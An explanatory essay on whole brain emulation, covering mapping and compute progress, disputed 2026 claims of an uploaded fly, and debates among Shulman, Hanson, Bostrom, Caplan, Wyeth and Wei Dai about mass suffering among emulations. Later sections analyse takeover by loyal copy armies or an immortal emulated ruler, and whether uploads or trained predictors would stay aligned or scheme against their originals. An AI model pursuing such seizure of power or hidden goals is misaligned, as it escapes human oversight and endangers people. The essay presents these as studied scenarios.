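# Choosing the first uploaded people and regulating emulation societies to prevent mass suffering

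## What an uploaded mind is and how close the first human one is

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology that would scan a brain in great detail and then run a software model that reproduces its functioning. The running software mind is called an emulation. An emulation of a human is also called an upload or an uploaded person, and the biological person whose brain was scanned is called the original. Nobody has yet emulated a human, or even a mouse. If it becomes possible, someone will have to decide whose brain to copy first and what others may do to the copies. As precautions, writers on the subject have proposed choosing the first uploaded people carefully and putting laws in place for the societies that emulations would form.

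A program can behave like a person without being an uploaded mind. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses a distinction between simulation and emulation from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for the field. A simulation gives the same outputs as its target for the same inputs, while an emulation does so by implementing the same internal causal dynamics at some chosen level of biophysical detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably make up a memory. An emulation would retrieve the memory or find that it has none. Anyone who picks a candidate for her kindness therefore wants an emulation that preserves whatever in her brain produces it,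 rather than a good imitation of her prose.

### From a brain to a running program

Ideally, researchers record the brain's activity while it is alive, because a wiring map shows which cells connect but not how fast or how strongly each one responds. After death, technicians fix the tissue chemically to preserve its structure, remove the brain, and cut it into sections that are often only tens of nanometres thick. This destroys the brain, so current methods cannot scan a person and leave them alive.

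Electron microscopes then photograph every section at a resolution that shows individual synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. The images reveal little about the molecules at those junctions, which partly determine how strong a connection is. Expansion microscopy, the main alternative, swells the tissue in a polymer until light microscopes can resolve the synapses, and it keeps molecular labels in place. Software aligns the images and follows each neuron from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes, which is called proofreading. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them.

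To run a connectome as a simulation, modellers have to give each neuron equations. In the simplest common version, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a cell adds up its inputs, loses charge over time, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The more detailed Hodgkin-Huxley models track the ion channels that make a real neuron fire. Synapses can have fixed strengths or strengths that change with use, and an emulation with only fixed synapses could not learn. The modellers then tune the unknown quantities until the network reproduces the recorded activity, and connect it to a simulated body in a simulated world. Finally, they compare the results with recordings and behaviour that they did not use for tuning.

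Tuning is the weak point in emulating a human brain. Recordings of single human neurons come only from patients in clinical settings and cover tiny volumes, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording whole mammalian brains to stay extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They propose learning the rule that links structure to function in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can hope to measure both, and applying it to brains where only the structure is available. The plan is reasonable, but nobody knows yet whether a rule learned from these animals will hold for people.

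### What software allows

Whoever controls the computer can copy an emulation, save its state as a snapshot, pause it and resume it years later, delete it, edit it, and change its running speed. An emulation's subjective time is clock time multiplied by its running speed relative to a human. At ten times human speed, it lives through a subjective year in about 37 days of clock time.

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman, then a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk research group, described how an employer might use the ability to save and copy emulations. People work far better when they are rested and interested than when they are tired or bored, so the employer could save an emulation's state at its peak, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy when the task is done. Shulman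 thought this might multiply output severalfold for jobs that take less than about an hour, but it would mean deleting enormous numbers of short-lived minds. The employer could also train a million copies by different methods, keep the best performers and delete the rest. Experimenters could alter the software to mimic drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes, though Shulman expected most such alterations to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill.

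He also thought copying could help with selection. A fresh copy has the motives and loyalties of the saved state it came from, so examiners could put copies through staged situations, watch the software directly, and learn far more about a character than they could by interviewing a biological person, though these tests would themselves be done to minds. All the emulations descended from one scan form a lineage that could grow to any size, so choosing one person may mean choosing a large part of a population.

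These are deductions from how software works, and no one has observed any of them in a mind. But Eon Systems (2026), a San Francisco start-up that wants to build the technology, has already advertised a future upload as "editable" and able to run faster than real time.

### How much of a brain anyone has mapped

The largest brain mapped completely so far is that of an adult fruit fly. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, reconstructed 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses from a single female. Earlier complete maps covered a worm with about 300 neurons and a fly larva with about 3,000. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, about 600,000 times as many as the adult fly.

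Researchers have mapped only pieces of mammal brains. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes the wiring of a block of roughly one cubic millimetre, which Francis Crick had used in 1979 as his example of something not worth asking for. The team first recorded about 75,000 neurons in a living mouse while it watched video clips. They then cut the tissue into almost 28,000 sections, watching the cutting machine in shifts around the clock for twelve days, and ran five electron microscopes for about six months. The block holds more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses, but it is only about 0.2 per cent of a mouse brain, and the team has proofread only some of its neurons. The best human sample is of similar size, less than a millionth of the brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues count 104 fully proofread neurons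 in it.

The usual source for the cost of mapping a whole mouse brain is *Scaling connectomics*, which the British research charity Wellcome published in 2023. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay of January 2026, it estimates that imaging would cost $200–300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running continuously for about five years, and that human proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion. The whole project would take up to 17 years. E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit that is developing a way to avoid most of the proofreading, puts proofreading at more than 95 per cent of the total cost.

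The essay, which drew on a year of research into brain emulation, put the figure at about five years and $100 million, roughly 70 to 210 times cheaper. The saving rests on three advances. Expansion microscopy can now enlarge tissue twentyfold. E11 Bio's protein barcodes give neurons distinct colours, so software can match up broken fragments. PATHFINDER, a tracing tool from Google Research, processes about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. At that rate a cubic millimetre takes about 15,000 hours, so finishing a mouse brain in five years would require some 170 such streams running in parallel. That seems feasible, but the $100 million is a projection by an enthusiast, nobody has mapped a mouse brain this way, and Zanichelli and colleagues still describe the barcoding as a proof of concept.

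Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the raw images of a mouse brain would take up about one exabyte (a billion gigabytes), and those of a human brain 2,000 to 2,800 times as much. If cost rose in proportion to the data, the optimistic price for a mouse would become $200–280 billion for one person. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 in the original worm project to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, but costs would have to keep falling for a long time to make a human brain affordable.

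Recording neural activity lags behind mapping the brain. No team has yet captured more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution. The closest recordings cover about 80 per cent of the brain in zebrafish larvae and half the nervous system in the worm, mostly at frame rates too slow to catch individual spikes. Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, by the same authors' estimate. Asimov Press' essayist still finds it plausible that people reading in 2026 will live to see a human brain running on a computer, "likely in the next few decades".

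### The simulated fly of March 2026

On 8 March 2026, Eon Systems' chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The accompanying video showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean itself, and eating. Two days later, the company published *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), a technical post that is much more cautious than the announcement.

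The company had combined parts that other scientists had published. The brain was a 2024 model by Philip Shiu and colleagues, in which about 140,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons are wired according to the fly connectome. The body was NeuroMechFly, a physical model with 87 joints, built from an X-ray scan of a real fly. The two models run in a loop with 15-millisecond steps. When virtual sugar touches a leg, for example, it activates taste neurons in the brain model, and activity spreads through the network. The program then reads a handful of descending neurons, which carry commands from brain to body, and turns their activity into instructions such as "go forward", "turn" or "groom". Controllers in the body model carry out the instruction, and the fly's movement changes what it senses.

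The problem is the controllers, since Eon's body model could already walk before anyone attached a brain to it. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect's counterpart to a spinal cord, turn commands into coordinated steps. Eon modelled none of them. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston pointed out in *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026) that a short script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) argues that even a random signal sent through such a body could pass for fly behaviour.

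The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* covers a preprint from another group, published two weeks after Eon's announcement, in which a neural network based on a worm's connectome drives a digital fly's body. The preprint's warning is about deep learning, which Eon didn't use to build its brain model, so the result does not directly refute Eon's work. But it makes lifelike movement look like very weak evidence about the brain controlling it.

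Other specialists were blunt. In Robert Hart's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), written for The Verge, the Harvard neurobiologist Alexander Bates complained that Eon had never explained its figure of 91 per cent "behavior accuracy", and added: "Also, the fly does not fly." Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University said the company was "not even close" to capturing the full brain, because the wiring map lacks neurotransmitters and connection strengths. (Eon's model does include neurotransmitters, but as predictions from images.) Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and an adviser to Eon, had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*

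Eon concedes most of the technical points. In its post, it calls the visual activity in the video "somewhat decorative", lists learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger as largely missing, and warns against reading the result as proof that wiring alone can produce a fly's full range of behavior. But Andregg still defended the word "upload", telling Hart that uploading comes in levels and that he thought the fly was conscious "in a limited sense". In Gizmodo's *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind Uploading?*, the neuroscientist Karl Friston called this kind of inference a category error.

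The dispute over the word matters to anyone choosing whom to upload. Carboncopies wants validation to check whether the model's neurons fire in the patterns and rhythms of the living animal, and whether the model carries the memories of one particular individual. Eon's fly fails the second test because its makers assembled it from data on several animals. A human model built the same way would be a generic person, and the care taken in choosing the candidate would be wasted.

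How exact a copy has to be is an open question, and readers debated it in the comments under Zeleznikow-Johnston's essay. One noted that artificial neural networks still work well after pruning, rounding and added noise, and expected large brains to tolerate errors at least as well. Another replied that those changes cause small, independent errors that tend to cancel out, whereas a mistake in one signalling pathway affects every cell in the same direction. A dose of LSD puts perhaps a millionth of a gram into the brain and changes the whole mind. I think most neuroscientists would agree with the second reader, at least until someone can list the pathways that matter.

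### How much computing one emulation needs

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes between 0.3 and 4 million arithmetic operations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory, using models that treat the neuron as a single point or as five linked compartments. The human column below multiplies those figures by 86 billion, assuming that a human neuron needs no more computation or memory than a mouse neuron. A petaFLOP/s is a million billion operations per second. The processor in the last row is Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, which has 288 gigabytes of memory.

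| | Mouse (70 million neurons) | Human (86 billion neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 0.02–0.28 petaFLOP/s | 26–340 petaFLOP/s |
| Memory | 1–2 terabytes | 1,300–2,600 terabytes |
| Processors needed just to hold the model | 4–7 | about 4,500–9,000 |

One such processor is fast enough to run a mouse brain model but doesn't have enough memory to hold it. Memory and the links between processors are the main obstacles at mammalian scale, and the estimates don't account for those links.

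Simulating a brain has proved harder in practice than the table suggests. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. According to Asimov Press, it ran at 1/120 of real speed and covered about five minutes of brain time, which works out to ten hours of computing. The team had guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, which was far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. If speed scaled in proportion to the number of processors, running even this simplified model in real time would have taken 1.7 million of them.

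So the neuron models alone leave a thirteenfold spread, and the uncertainty over which biological details matter is surely wider. If an emulation has to track individual molecules, every number in the table is far too low. If the table is roughly right, the first human emulation will need a large data centre, which would make the earliest uploads fairly easy to count and inspect until hardware gets cheaper.

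Other forms of AI may well come before emulations. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work, and that the case for funding them early depends largely on a global AI moratorium that would give emulation time to mature.

### Where the proposal comes from

The idea of choosing the first uploads carefully goes back at least to Shulman's 2010 paper, where it follows from an argument about competition. If emulations are cheap to copy, employers will keep copying them until wages fall to the cost of the hardware. At that point a small advantage in productivity decides which lineages survive. Emulations that accept deletion have such an advantage, because an employer can use them in all the ways described above without resistance. Shulman therefore expected an unregulated market to fill with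 what he called superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

Shulman saw two dangers in this. Competition would push lineages to make risky alterations to their own minds, and might produce a population that earlier humans and emulations would have thought worthless. Alternatively, one superorganism or an alliance of them might end the competition by taking control. Identical, loyal copies could staff an entire police force and army, with a fresh copy replacing each one before its views could drift. Such a power could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. Much would depend on the values of the minds that started the process, so he suggested shaping the character of early emulations "through careful selection, testing, and cultivation".

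That phrase is nearly all he wrote on the matter. He did not say what to select for or who should select, and he worried more about the loss of human values and humanity's potential than about suffering itself.

In a 2025 discussion under the LessWrong forum post *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Cole Wyeth and Wei Dai debated whether uploading would solve AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Wyeth, who works on alignment, said he also feared suffering risks, meaning suffering on a scale far beyond any so far seen on Earth. He said that good government of an emulation society could prevent them, through measures such as carefully selecting the first few batches of uploads and establishing regulations. He did not think this would be easy. He noted that countries with animal cruelty laws also have factory farms, and that although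 emulations might be easier to monitor than animals or people, far more of them could suffer.

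## How suffering on a mass scale could arise among emulations

Writers on emulation have described five ways an emulation society could produce vast suffering. The owner of a private computer could abuse emulations in secret. Free copying could push wages down until they cover only the rent of the hardware. Employers could start a fresh copy of a worker for each short task and delete it afterwards. Researchers could run thousands of altered copies, many of them mentally ill. A cruel ruler who does not age could hold power indefinitely.

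Of these five routes to mass suffering, only private abuse and tyranny require someone to be cruel, or at least indifferent to suffering they could stop. Competition alone could lead to the falling wages, the disposable workers and the failed experiments, because anyone who holds back loses out to someone who doesn't. All five are deductions about a technology that doesn't exist, and all assume that emulations can feel.

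### Why the numbers get so large

If someone runs 1,000 copies of an emulation at 1,000 times human speed for one week, each copy lives through 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years. Together they live through about 19,000 subjective years, or 240 lifetimes of 80 years.

High speed also leaves outsiders less time to step in. If a witness reports abuse on a Monday and the police shut the computer down on Thursday, each copy suffers for another eight years. But speed alone doesn't increase the total suffering, because the same hardware can run one copy at 1,000 times human speed or, if it has the memory, 1,000 copies at human speed, and the amount of experience is the same. The total depends on how much computing people can afford. By Zanichelli and colleagues' estimates, scaled up to a human brain, just holding 1,000 emulations in memory would take 4.5 to 9 million of today's best processors. The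 example therefore assumes far cheaper computing, and the danger grows as the price falls.

### Abuse on private computers

One route to mass suffering starts when someone steals or buys an emulation's saved state, runs it on his own machine and cuts it off from the outside world. The emulation can't leave, call for help or kill itself, and its owner can restart it as often as he likes.

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Robin Hanson, then an AI researcher and later an economist, warned that if pirates stole a single copy of an upload, millions of copies might end up working as tortured slaves in hidden places. Torture would leave no physical evidence. He expected uploads to become somewhat paranoid about security, to prefer physical bodies with skulls that destroy their contents when someone breaks in, and to hesitate before travelling as data.

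Some people may abuse emulations for money or out of sadism, but others may not believe that they are hurting anyone. Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason, wrote in a post for Econlib (2016) that he expects people to treat emulations worse than they treat other mammals, and more like characters in a video game. His evidence was episodes of *The Twilight Zone* in which people lose all sympathy for someone once they learn that there is machinery inside. Television plots are weak evidence, but players do kill human-looking characters by the thousand because they are sure that the characters feel nothing. An owner who felt equally sure about an emulation would have no reason to stop mistreating it, and would be hard to detect.

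### Copying until wages meet the rent

Hanson's argument about wages begins with an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't mind whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which depends largely on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy can even start life in debt and pay for its own hardware. Copies need no childhood or training, so copying can continue as fast as factories make computers. It stops when wages fall to the lowest level at which she will still agree to another copy.

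Suppose the hardware for one emulation rents for $1 an hour and contract lawyers initially earn $50 an hour. Suppose also that clients spend a total of $50,000 an hour on contract lawyers whatever the rate, so at $50 an hour there is work for 1,000 lawyers.

| Lawyers at work | Hourly wage | Left after rent |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $50 | $49 |
| 2,000 | $25 | $24 |
| 10,000 | $5 | $4 |
| about 45,500 | $1.10 | $0.10 |
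| 50,000 | $1 | nothing |

The first copies earn $49 an hour more than they cost, so lenders will pay for them. An upload who insists on $5 an hour, to have some leisure and savings, stops making copies when there are 10,000 lawyers. But if one competitor will accept $1.10, she keeps copying herself until there are about 45,500 lawyers, nearly all of them her copies. The upload who wanted $5 is then out of work, and so is every human lawyer, since a human can't live on $1.10 an hour. Shulman adds that all this copying would raise the price of computing, so wages may fall only until they equal the rent on the computers, somewhat above a dollar an hour. The difference would go to whoever owns the computers.

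Hanson's argument that wages would fall requires very few willing uploads, only enough that they can't conspire to keep wages high. He thought that billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job. Values would then evolve. Investors would look for capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, because those people would be the most likely to repay their loans. Leisure that did not pay for itself would disappear, along with any reluctance to create copies that would probably run out of money and lose their hardware.

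Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, used the same economics to ask what would be left of human life. He reckoned that an upload population could double in days or less. Even if civilisation expanded in all directions at the speed of light, its resources would grow only with the square of the time elapsed, so the exponentially growing population would soon outstrip them. Income would fall to subsistence almost at once, and a welfare programme guaranteeing every new copy an income would go bankrupt. In one of his two scenarios, humour, love, sport and art die out because they aren't profitable, and what remains is "non-stop high-intensity drudgery". In the other, uploads buy one mental function after another from specialist suppliers until nothing conscious is left. Nobody would suffer in that world, though Bostrom thinks it would have lost everything of value.

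Bostrom considered whether play might survive as a way of showing off, as the peacock's tail has. He doubted it, because emulations don't need to attract mates and an auditor could inspect a mind's qualities directly. He meant the scenarios to shake people's confidence in progress and did not claim they would happen.

He argues that some people alive today would happily make many copies of themselves and give up all leisure to get ahead, and that if even a few of them are uploaded, their copies will come to dominate the population. Other emulations could also become like them later through learning or self-modification. On this view, a well-chosen first group could keep wages up only until others were allowed to upload, unless copying were also regulated.

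### Whether a hard life would be a bad one

Hanson did not regard his own forecast as a catastrophe. He argued that people who would hate a life of poverty and hard work will refuse to let anyone copy them. The people with millions of copies will be those who think such a life worth having, so "most uploads would value life even when life is hard or short". They would not see the fall in income per copy as a loss, since they chose many poorer copies over one rich one, much as parents choose the expense of children over a life of leisure. He also expected total wealth to rise, and humans who owned shares in it could stop working and still get richer.

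An emulation on the lowest wage need not be hungry, cold or ill, because software provides its body. Its misery is also limited, since a worker too miserable to do the job can't pay the rent. Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* points out that nearly all humans lived near subsistence until a few hundred years ago, and that a billion still do. Caplan objected in a reply on his blog Bet On It, also titled *The Age of Em*, that no middle-class parent would be comforted to hear this about a child's future.

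Hanson's argument is a good reason not to treat low wages as proof of mass suffering. But he infers how a copy will feel from what the person agreed to before being copied, and people can cling to life and keep working through a great deal of pain. Hanson himself gave an example in *The Future of Slavery*, a mid-2016 post on Overcoming Bias. He thought it plausible that enslaved people on American plantations produced more under the threat of pain even though they were worse off for it, and he observed that humans can live long, productive lives while feeling pain they strongly dislike. Competition would select for contentment only to the extent that it improves the work or makes people more willing to be copied. It probably does both to some extent, but nobody knows how much.

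### Workers who last an hour

Shulman described copying a worker at peak freshness for a short task and then deleting the copy. Staffing a single job this way around the clock, with a new copy every hour, would mean creating and deleting 8,760 copies a year. A thousand such jobs would require almost nine million.

Whether those copies suffer depends on what they think of deletion. Each starts out rested and interested and may enjoy its hour. If it wants to go on living, it spends the hour either knowing that it is about to die or believing a lie. Shulman expected such workers to try to escape, so employers would prefer workers who don't mind being deleted.

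This is how competition produces Shulman's superorganisms, whose members accept deletion for the sake of the group. In the earlier example, lawyers earn $1.10 an hour. If a fresh copy does three times as much work as an ordinary emulation, it earns $3.30. Its lineage can then offer $3 for hardware that used to cost $1, and ordinary emulations can no longer pay their rent. A superorganism can also delete its less successful versions without protest. Because its members won't make extra copies for private gain, it can keep the price of its skills high without help from the courts.

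National laws might not hold back superorganisms for long. Shulman thought emulation economies might double in size within weeks, so a country that allowed superorganisms could soon overpower one that banned them. It might also be more willing to fight. He imagined a war in which the winner loses 90 per cent of its people. Ordinary citizens would see that as a disaster, but a superorganism would see it as routine deletion and replace its losses using captured hardware.

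Employers would not find it hard to recruit people willing to be deleted while a copy of them carried on. Shulman cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Because the new body replaces the old one, the survey doesn't show that these philosophers would accept deletion while a sibling copy carried on. But an employer needs only one person who would, since that person can be copied. Hanson similarly predicted in 1994 that evolution would favour uploads who think of losing a copy as little worse than forgetting a drunken party.

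If Shulman is right, dread of deletion would be worst in the early years, when many workers still minded being deleted, and would fade as lineages willing to be deleted took over.

Hanson disagreed with much of this in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*. He argued that in both nature and business, loyalty and shared values hold small units together but weaken as the units grow, because finding and removing differences takes a lot of resources. A lineage that kept returning to one saved state would innovate less, since there may be no way to merge what its copies have learned in different jobs. Moulding minds for extreme loyalty might also make them less agile. Hanson argued that most of the gains Shulman described are available more cheaply through property rights, contracts and trade. For example, before being copied, an emulation could agree that the copy would start with certain resources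 and that its life would end when it could no longer pay for itself.

These are strong objections to a superorganism that spans a whole civilisation, but they are much weaker against the scenario of workers who last only an hour, because such contracts would also produce enormous numbers of short lives. Hanson accepted that all the workers in some range of tasks would probably be copies of one intensively trained emulation.

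### Experiments on altered copies

Shulman expected most alterations to damage an emulation's mind. Researchers would still have good reason to keep trying, because they could copy one success into every worker in a lineage. Suppose a company runs 10,000 altered copies for a month at $1 an hour each. That costs $7.2 million and produces more than 800 years of experience, much of it in damaged minds. If the lineage has ten million workers earning $1 an hour, and one alteration makes them 1 per cent more productive, the company gets its money back in three days.

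Hanson thought that someone might try to change what uploads value by using drugs, or even torture, and rerunning the experiment from an identical starting point. He did not recommend this, and he suspected that human values already vary enough to make it unnecessary, but he expected that someone would do it if it worked. He also warned that, before any market for uploads exists, early models that get important details wrong, such as the hormonal regulation of emotion, would probably go mad or attempt suicide. The first successful human emulation may therefore come after a series of failures that could suffer.

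Animals would probably be emulated before people. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* describes proposals to replace laboratory animals with emulated ones. This would spare the real animals, but if the emulations can feel, they would suffer instead.

Researchers' access to emulations makes such experiments possible, but it could also make them safer. *Digital suffering*, a 2022 paper in the journal *Inquiry*, proposes creating only advanced digital minds whose workings people can monitor, and keeping them out of states that show the functional signs of suffering. It argues that emulation suits this approach especially well, and that other ways of building digital minds are morally riskier. The method could spare many experimental subjects from suffering if researchers know which signs to look for and are willing to stop when they see them.

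### Whether employers would enslave emulations

In June and July 2016, Hanson and Caplan argued on their blogs about whether emulations would be free to refuse work. In a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Caplan had asked why employers would not just copy the most "robot-like" humans, uncomplaining workaholics with hardly any personal life.

Caplan then argued that most people will not see emulations as human, so the law will not treat them as human. He expected humans to decide which brains to copy and what the copies wake up to, and to follow their own interests unless moral or legal barriers stop them. Slave masters in the past had one selfish reason for restraint. They didn't know how much each slave could do, so if they set a quota too high, they ended up punishing people who were already doing their best. Copying removes that uncertainty. An employer can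 run a few dozen copies under threat of death, record what they achieve, and demand the same from all the others on pain of torture. Caplan thought rebellion unlikely because the employer would have chosen docile people to copy.

Caplan concluded that a large majority of emulations would in effect be slaves. This didn't trouble him, because he thinks they wouldn't be conscious and would feel "no more pain than paper in a paper-shredder". But if emulations can feel, the outcome he predicts would be a disaster.

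Hanson had already argued against this in *The Future of Slavery*, the post that Caplan was answering. He wrote that total control backed by pain suits simple work, such as rowing a galley or picking cotton. Complex jobs depend on attention, judgement and goodwill, and they give an angry worker more chances for sabotage. Even in the past, masters often let skilled slaves keep some of their earnings. Hanson expected most emulation jobs to be complex, and thought that ordinary debt would motivate workers well enough. He added that slaves had usually been a minority, about 10 per cent of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, complained that some statements in this review were wrong. The figure for the South is wrong, since the 1860 census counted about a third of the people in the slave states as enslaved.

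Before Hanson wrote that review, Caplan had objected on Bet On It that the research on motivation deals with workers who can quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and they built him a bomb quickly. When Hanson asked who thinks torture would make the world's most productive people more productive in the long run, Caplan replied, "If they're not free to quit, I think exactly that."

In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson pointed out that the first scans would destroy the brain. The first people scanned would therefore have to expect decent treatment for their emulations, unless someone killed them against their will. This protects volunteers only if their expectations prove right, and Hanson admitted that attitudes to slavery might change later.

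A reader of *The Future of Slavery* found a better economic argument for Hanson's side. If wages barely exceed the cost of staying alive, enslaving a worker gains the owner almost nothing, and the cost of guarding and punishing her could cancel that gain. But the same reader noted that an owner could terrorise one emulation thoroughly and then copy it, which would spread the expense over every copy.

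The evidence about complex work better supports Hanson, though neither he nor Caplan had data on workers whose employer can copy and restart them at will. But the outcome could be terrible even if Caplan is wrong about most emulations. Hanson conceded that total control would probably be the efficient choice for some jobs, and that if the law allowed it, copies of a single enslaved emulation could fill all those jobs. He estimated that about 0.3 per cent of people are in slavery today, and the same share of a trillion emulations would be three billion.

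### A ruler who does not age

Human dictators die, and their soldiers sometimes turn on them, but an emulated ruler could avoid both dangers. Software does not age, and Bostrom notes that backups stored in different places would make accidental death very unlikely. The army and police of loyal copies that Shulman describes could include one watcher for each of the other residents, which would make it very hard to conspire against the ruler.

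The ruler's own mind might be the weak point. Hanson thought that uploads might go mad in some unknown way after a few hundred or a few thousand subjective years. But a ruler could put that off by running slowly, or by going back to an earlier saved state and losing some memories.

Hanson did not expect uploads to seize power. He wrote that short people could in theory kill all the tall people tonight, but they don't, because the two groups live together and nobody knows which group would be next. He wanted uploads to live and work alongside everyone else for the same reason. This is sensible advice about uploads in general, but it offers little protection against a single ruler with an army of copies, who, unlike short people, would share the same loyalties and find it easy to organise a massacre.

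Such a ruler would have to be cruel, or callous enough to tolerate other people's cruelty. People might still create the office for good reasons. Bostrom argues that only a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could restrain the competition that erodes everything people value, because any country that protected leisure on its own would fall behind the rest. Shulman hoped that emulations of good character would form a singleton, but the first people uploaded would be well placed to take control of it whatever their character.

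## Why aligning AI does not settle the problem

Some people see uploading as a way around AI alignment. If nobody knows how to build a powerful machine that shares a person's goals, they suggest copying the person instead. Wyeth argued for this in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*. His argument is about whether an emulation would stay loyal to its original. A loyal emulation could still torment other emulations or be tormented by other people.

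### A copy that cares about its original

Alignment researchers worry that an agent much more capable than its makers will pursue goals of its own. Wyeth argues that an emulation made by scanning someone's brain, and run faster than the original thinks, need not do so. It would start out with the original's memories, friends and ambitions, so it would want much the same things. Wyeth expects that his own emulation would still want to protect his family, prevent human extinction and learn the answers to open problems in mathematics. He writes that he wouldn't exploit it and that it wouldn't scheme against him. He suspects that this is essentially the only example of such an agent, and says he has never seen another convincing plan for alignment.

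He makes a weak and a strong version of the claim. Weak upload sufficiency holds that a typical emulation cares "at least a little bit" about its original. If it took over the world, it would keep its original safe, try to improve her life, and not want its successors to kill her. Strong upload sufficiency holds that near-perfect alignment is possible, so that the emulation acts on the desires its original had before the scan, even if those desires concerned only the original's own well-being.

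Wyeth is confident of the weak claim, provided nobody makes a foolish mistake such as running the emulation 10,000 times faster than its surroundings until it goes insane. He thinks the strong claim is roughly true of some people and false of others. Torture could turn almost any emulation against its original, and even a devoted one would drift away from her unless it kept studying her. The evidence for both claims is mostly introspection about a situation nobody has experienced.

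Without a brain scanner, Wyeth would train a neural network from scratch to predict what a person does. Recordings from the person's brain would make the task easier, and trainers would use older and older recordings so that the network couldn't read off a decision the person had already made. But a good predictor need not resemble the person it predicts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, compares such a predictor to an alien actress who has to be cleverer than the human she plays. Wyeth thinks research on how networks generalise can deal with this problem. If it can't, training might produce something like that actress instead of a copy of the person, and the person's character would not guarantee its behaviour in new situations.

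Wyeth doesn't believe in a single set of "human values" that a machine could adopt, and he advocates only aligning one agent with one human. Even if an emulation were completely aligned with one person, everyone else would have to rely on that person's goodwill or on institutions that restrain her.

### Cruel copies and helpless ones

A commenter on Wyeth's post recalled meeting a charming chief executive who seemed to place no moral value on other people. The commenter thought an AI perfectly aligned with someone like that would be as dangerous as a rogue AI. At least one person somewhere would lovingly recreate Hell and start sending people there.

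Wyeth replied that this risk is much smaller than the one from unaligned AI. He wants to upload more than ten people once the technology is well tested, and eventually perhaps everyone. The decent ones could then band together and enforce norms, as people do now. That works if the decent emulations have comparable power and can see what the others are doing. But unlimited copying threatens their power, and the others can hide what they do on private computers.

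Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written about AI risk for many years, had the same worry on a larger scale. Wyeth had asked why it would matter if some uploads never worked out what they ought to want, since many people never do. Wei Dai answered that he was scared of people doing terrible things with "the resources of entire stars or galaxies", or wasting them on something far short of the best possible future. Wyeth isn't much troubled by waste, and is less concerned about losing 10 or 20 per cent of what the universe could offer than about human extinction. But he shared the fear of mass suffering, and proposed carefully selecting the first uploads and regulating emulation societies to prevent it. He called this a serious challenge but "somewhat distinct from alignment".

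Wyeth and Wei Dai were mostly discussing what uploads might do to others. Uploads can also be victims, and an emulation that loves its original can still end up on a stranger's computer. Another commenter doubted that governments would protect such an emulation for long. The commenter argued that democracies are stable partly because citizens could overthrow the government, which emulations on private servers could not do, and that the law would gradually come to favor those who can influence it. Wyeth objected that nobody can predict an emulation society in that much detail, and that people will plan very carefully once uploading looks practical. They may, but people could have said the same about other technologies that harmed those without a vote.

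In a talk summarised by the Foresight Institute (2023), the philosopher Robert Long distinguished alignment, which aims to make AI go well for humans, from AI welfare, which aims to make it go well for AI systems. He called emulations an "easy case" for welfare because they resemble humans closely. The table applies his distinction to uploads.

| | Aligning an emulation with its original | Preventing mass suffering among emulations |
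|---|---|---|
| What can go wrong | The copy is inaccurate, its values drift, or it turns on its original | An accurate copy is cruel, or owners and employers mistreat emulations |
| Who suffers | The original, and everyone else if the emulation gains power | Mainly emulations, possibly far more of them than there are humans |
| Tools | Better scans and training, comparison with the original, limits on self-modification | Screening of candidates, legal rights, limits on copying, inspection of computers |
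| Success | The emulation pursues its original's goals | Severe suffering stays rare, whoever controls the hardware |

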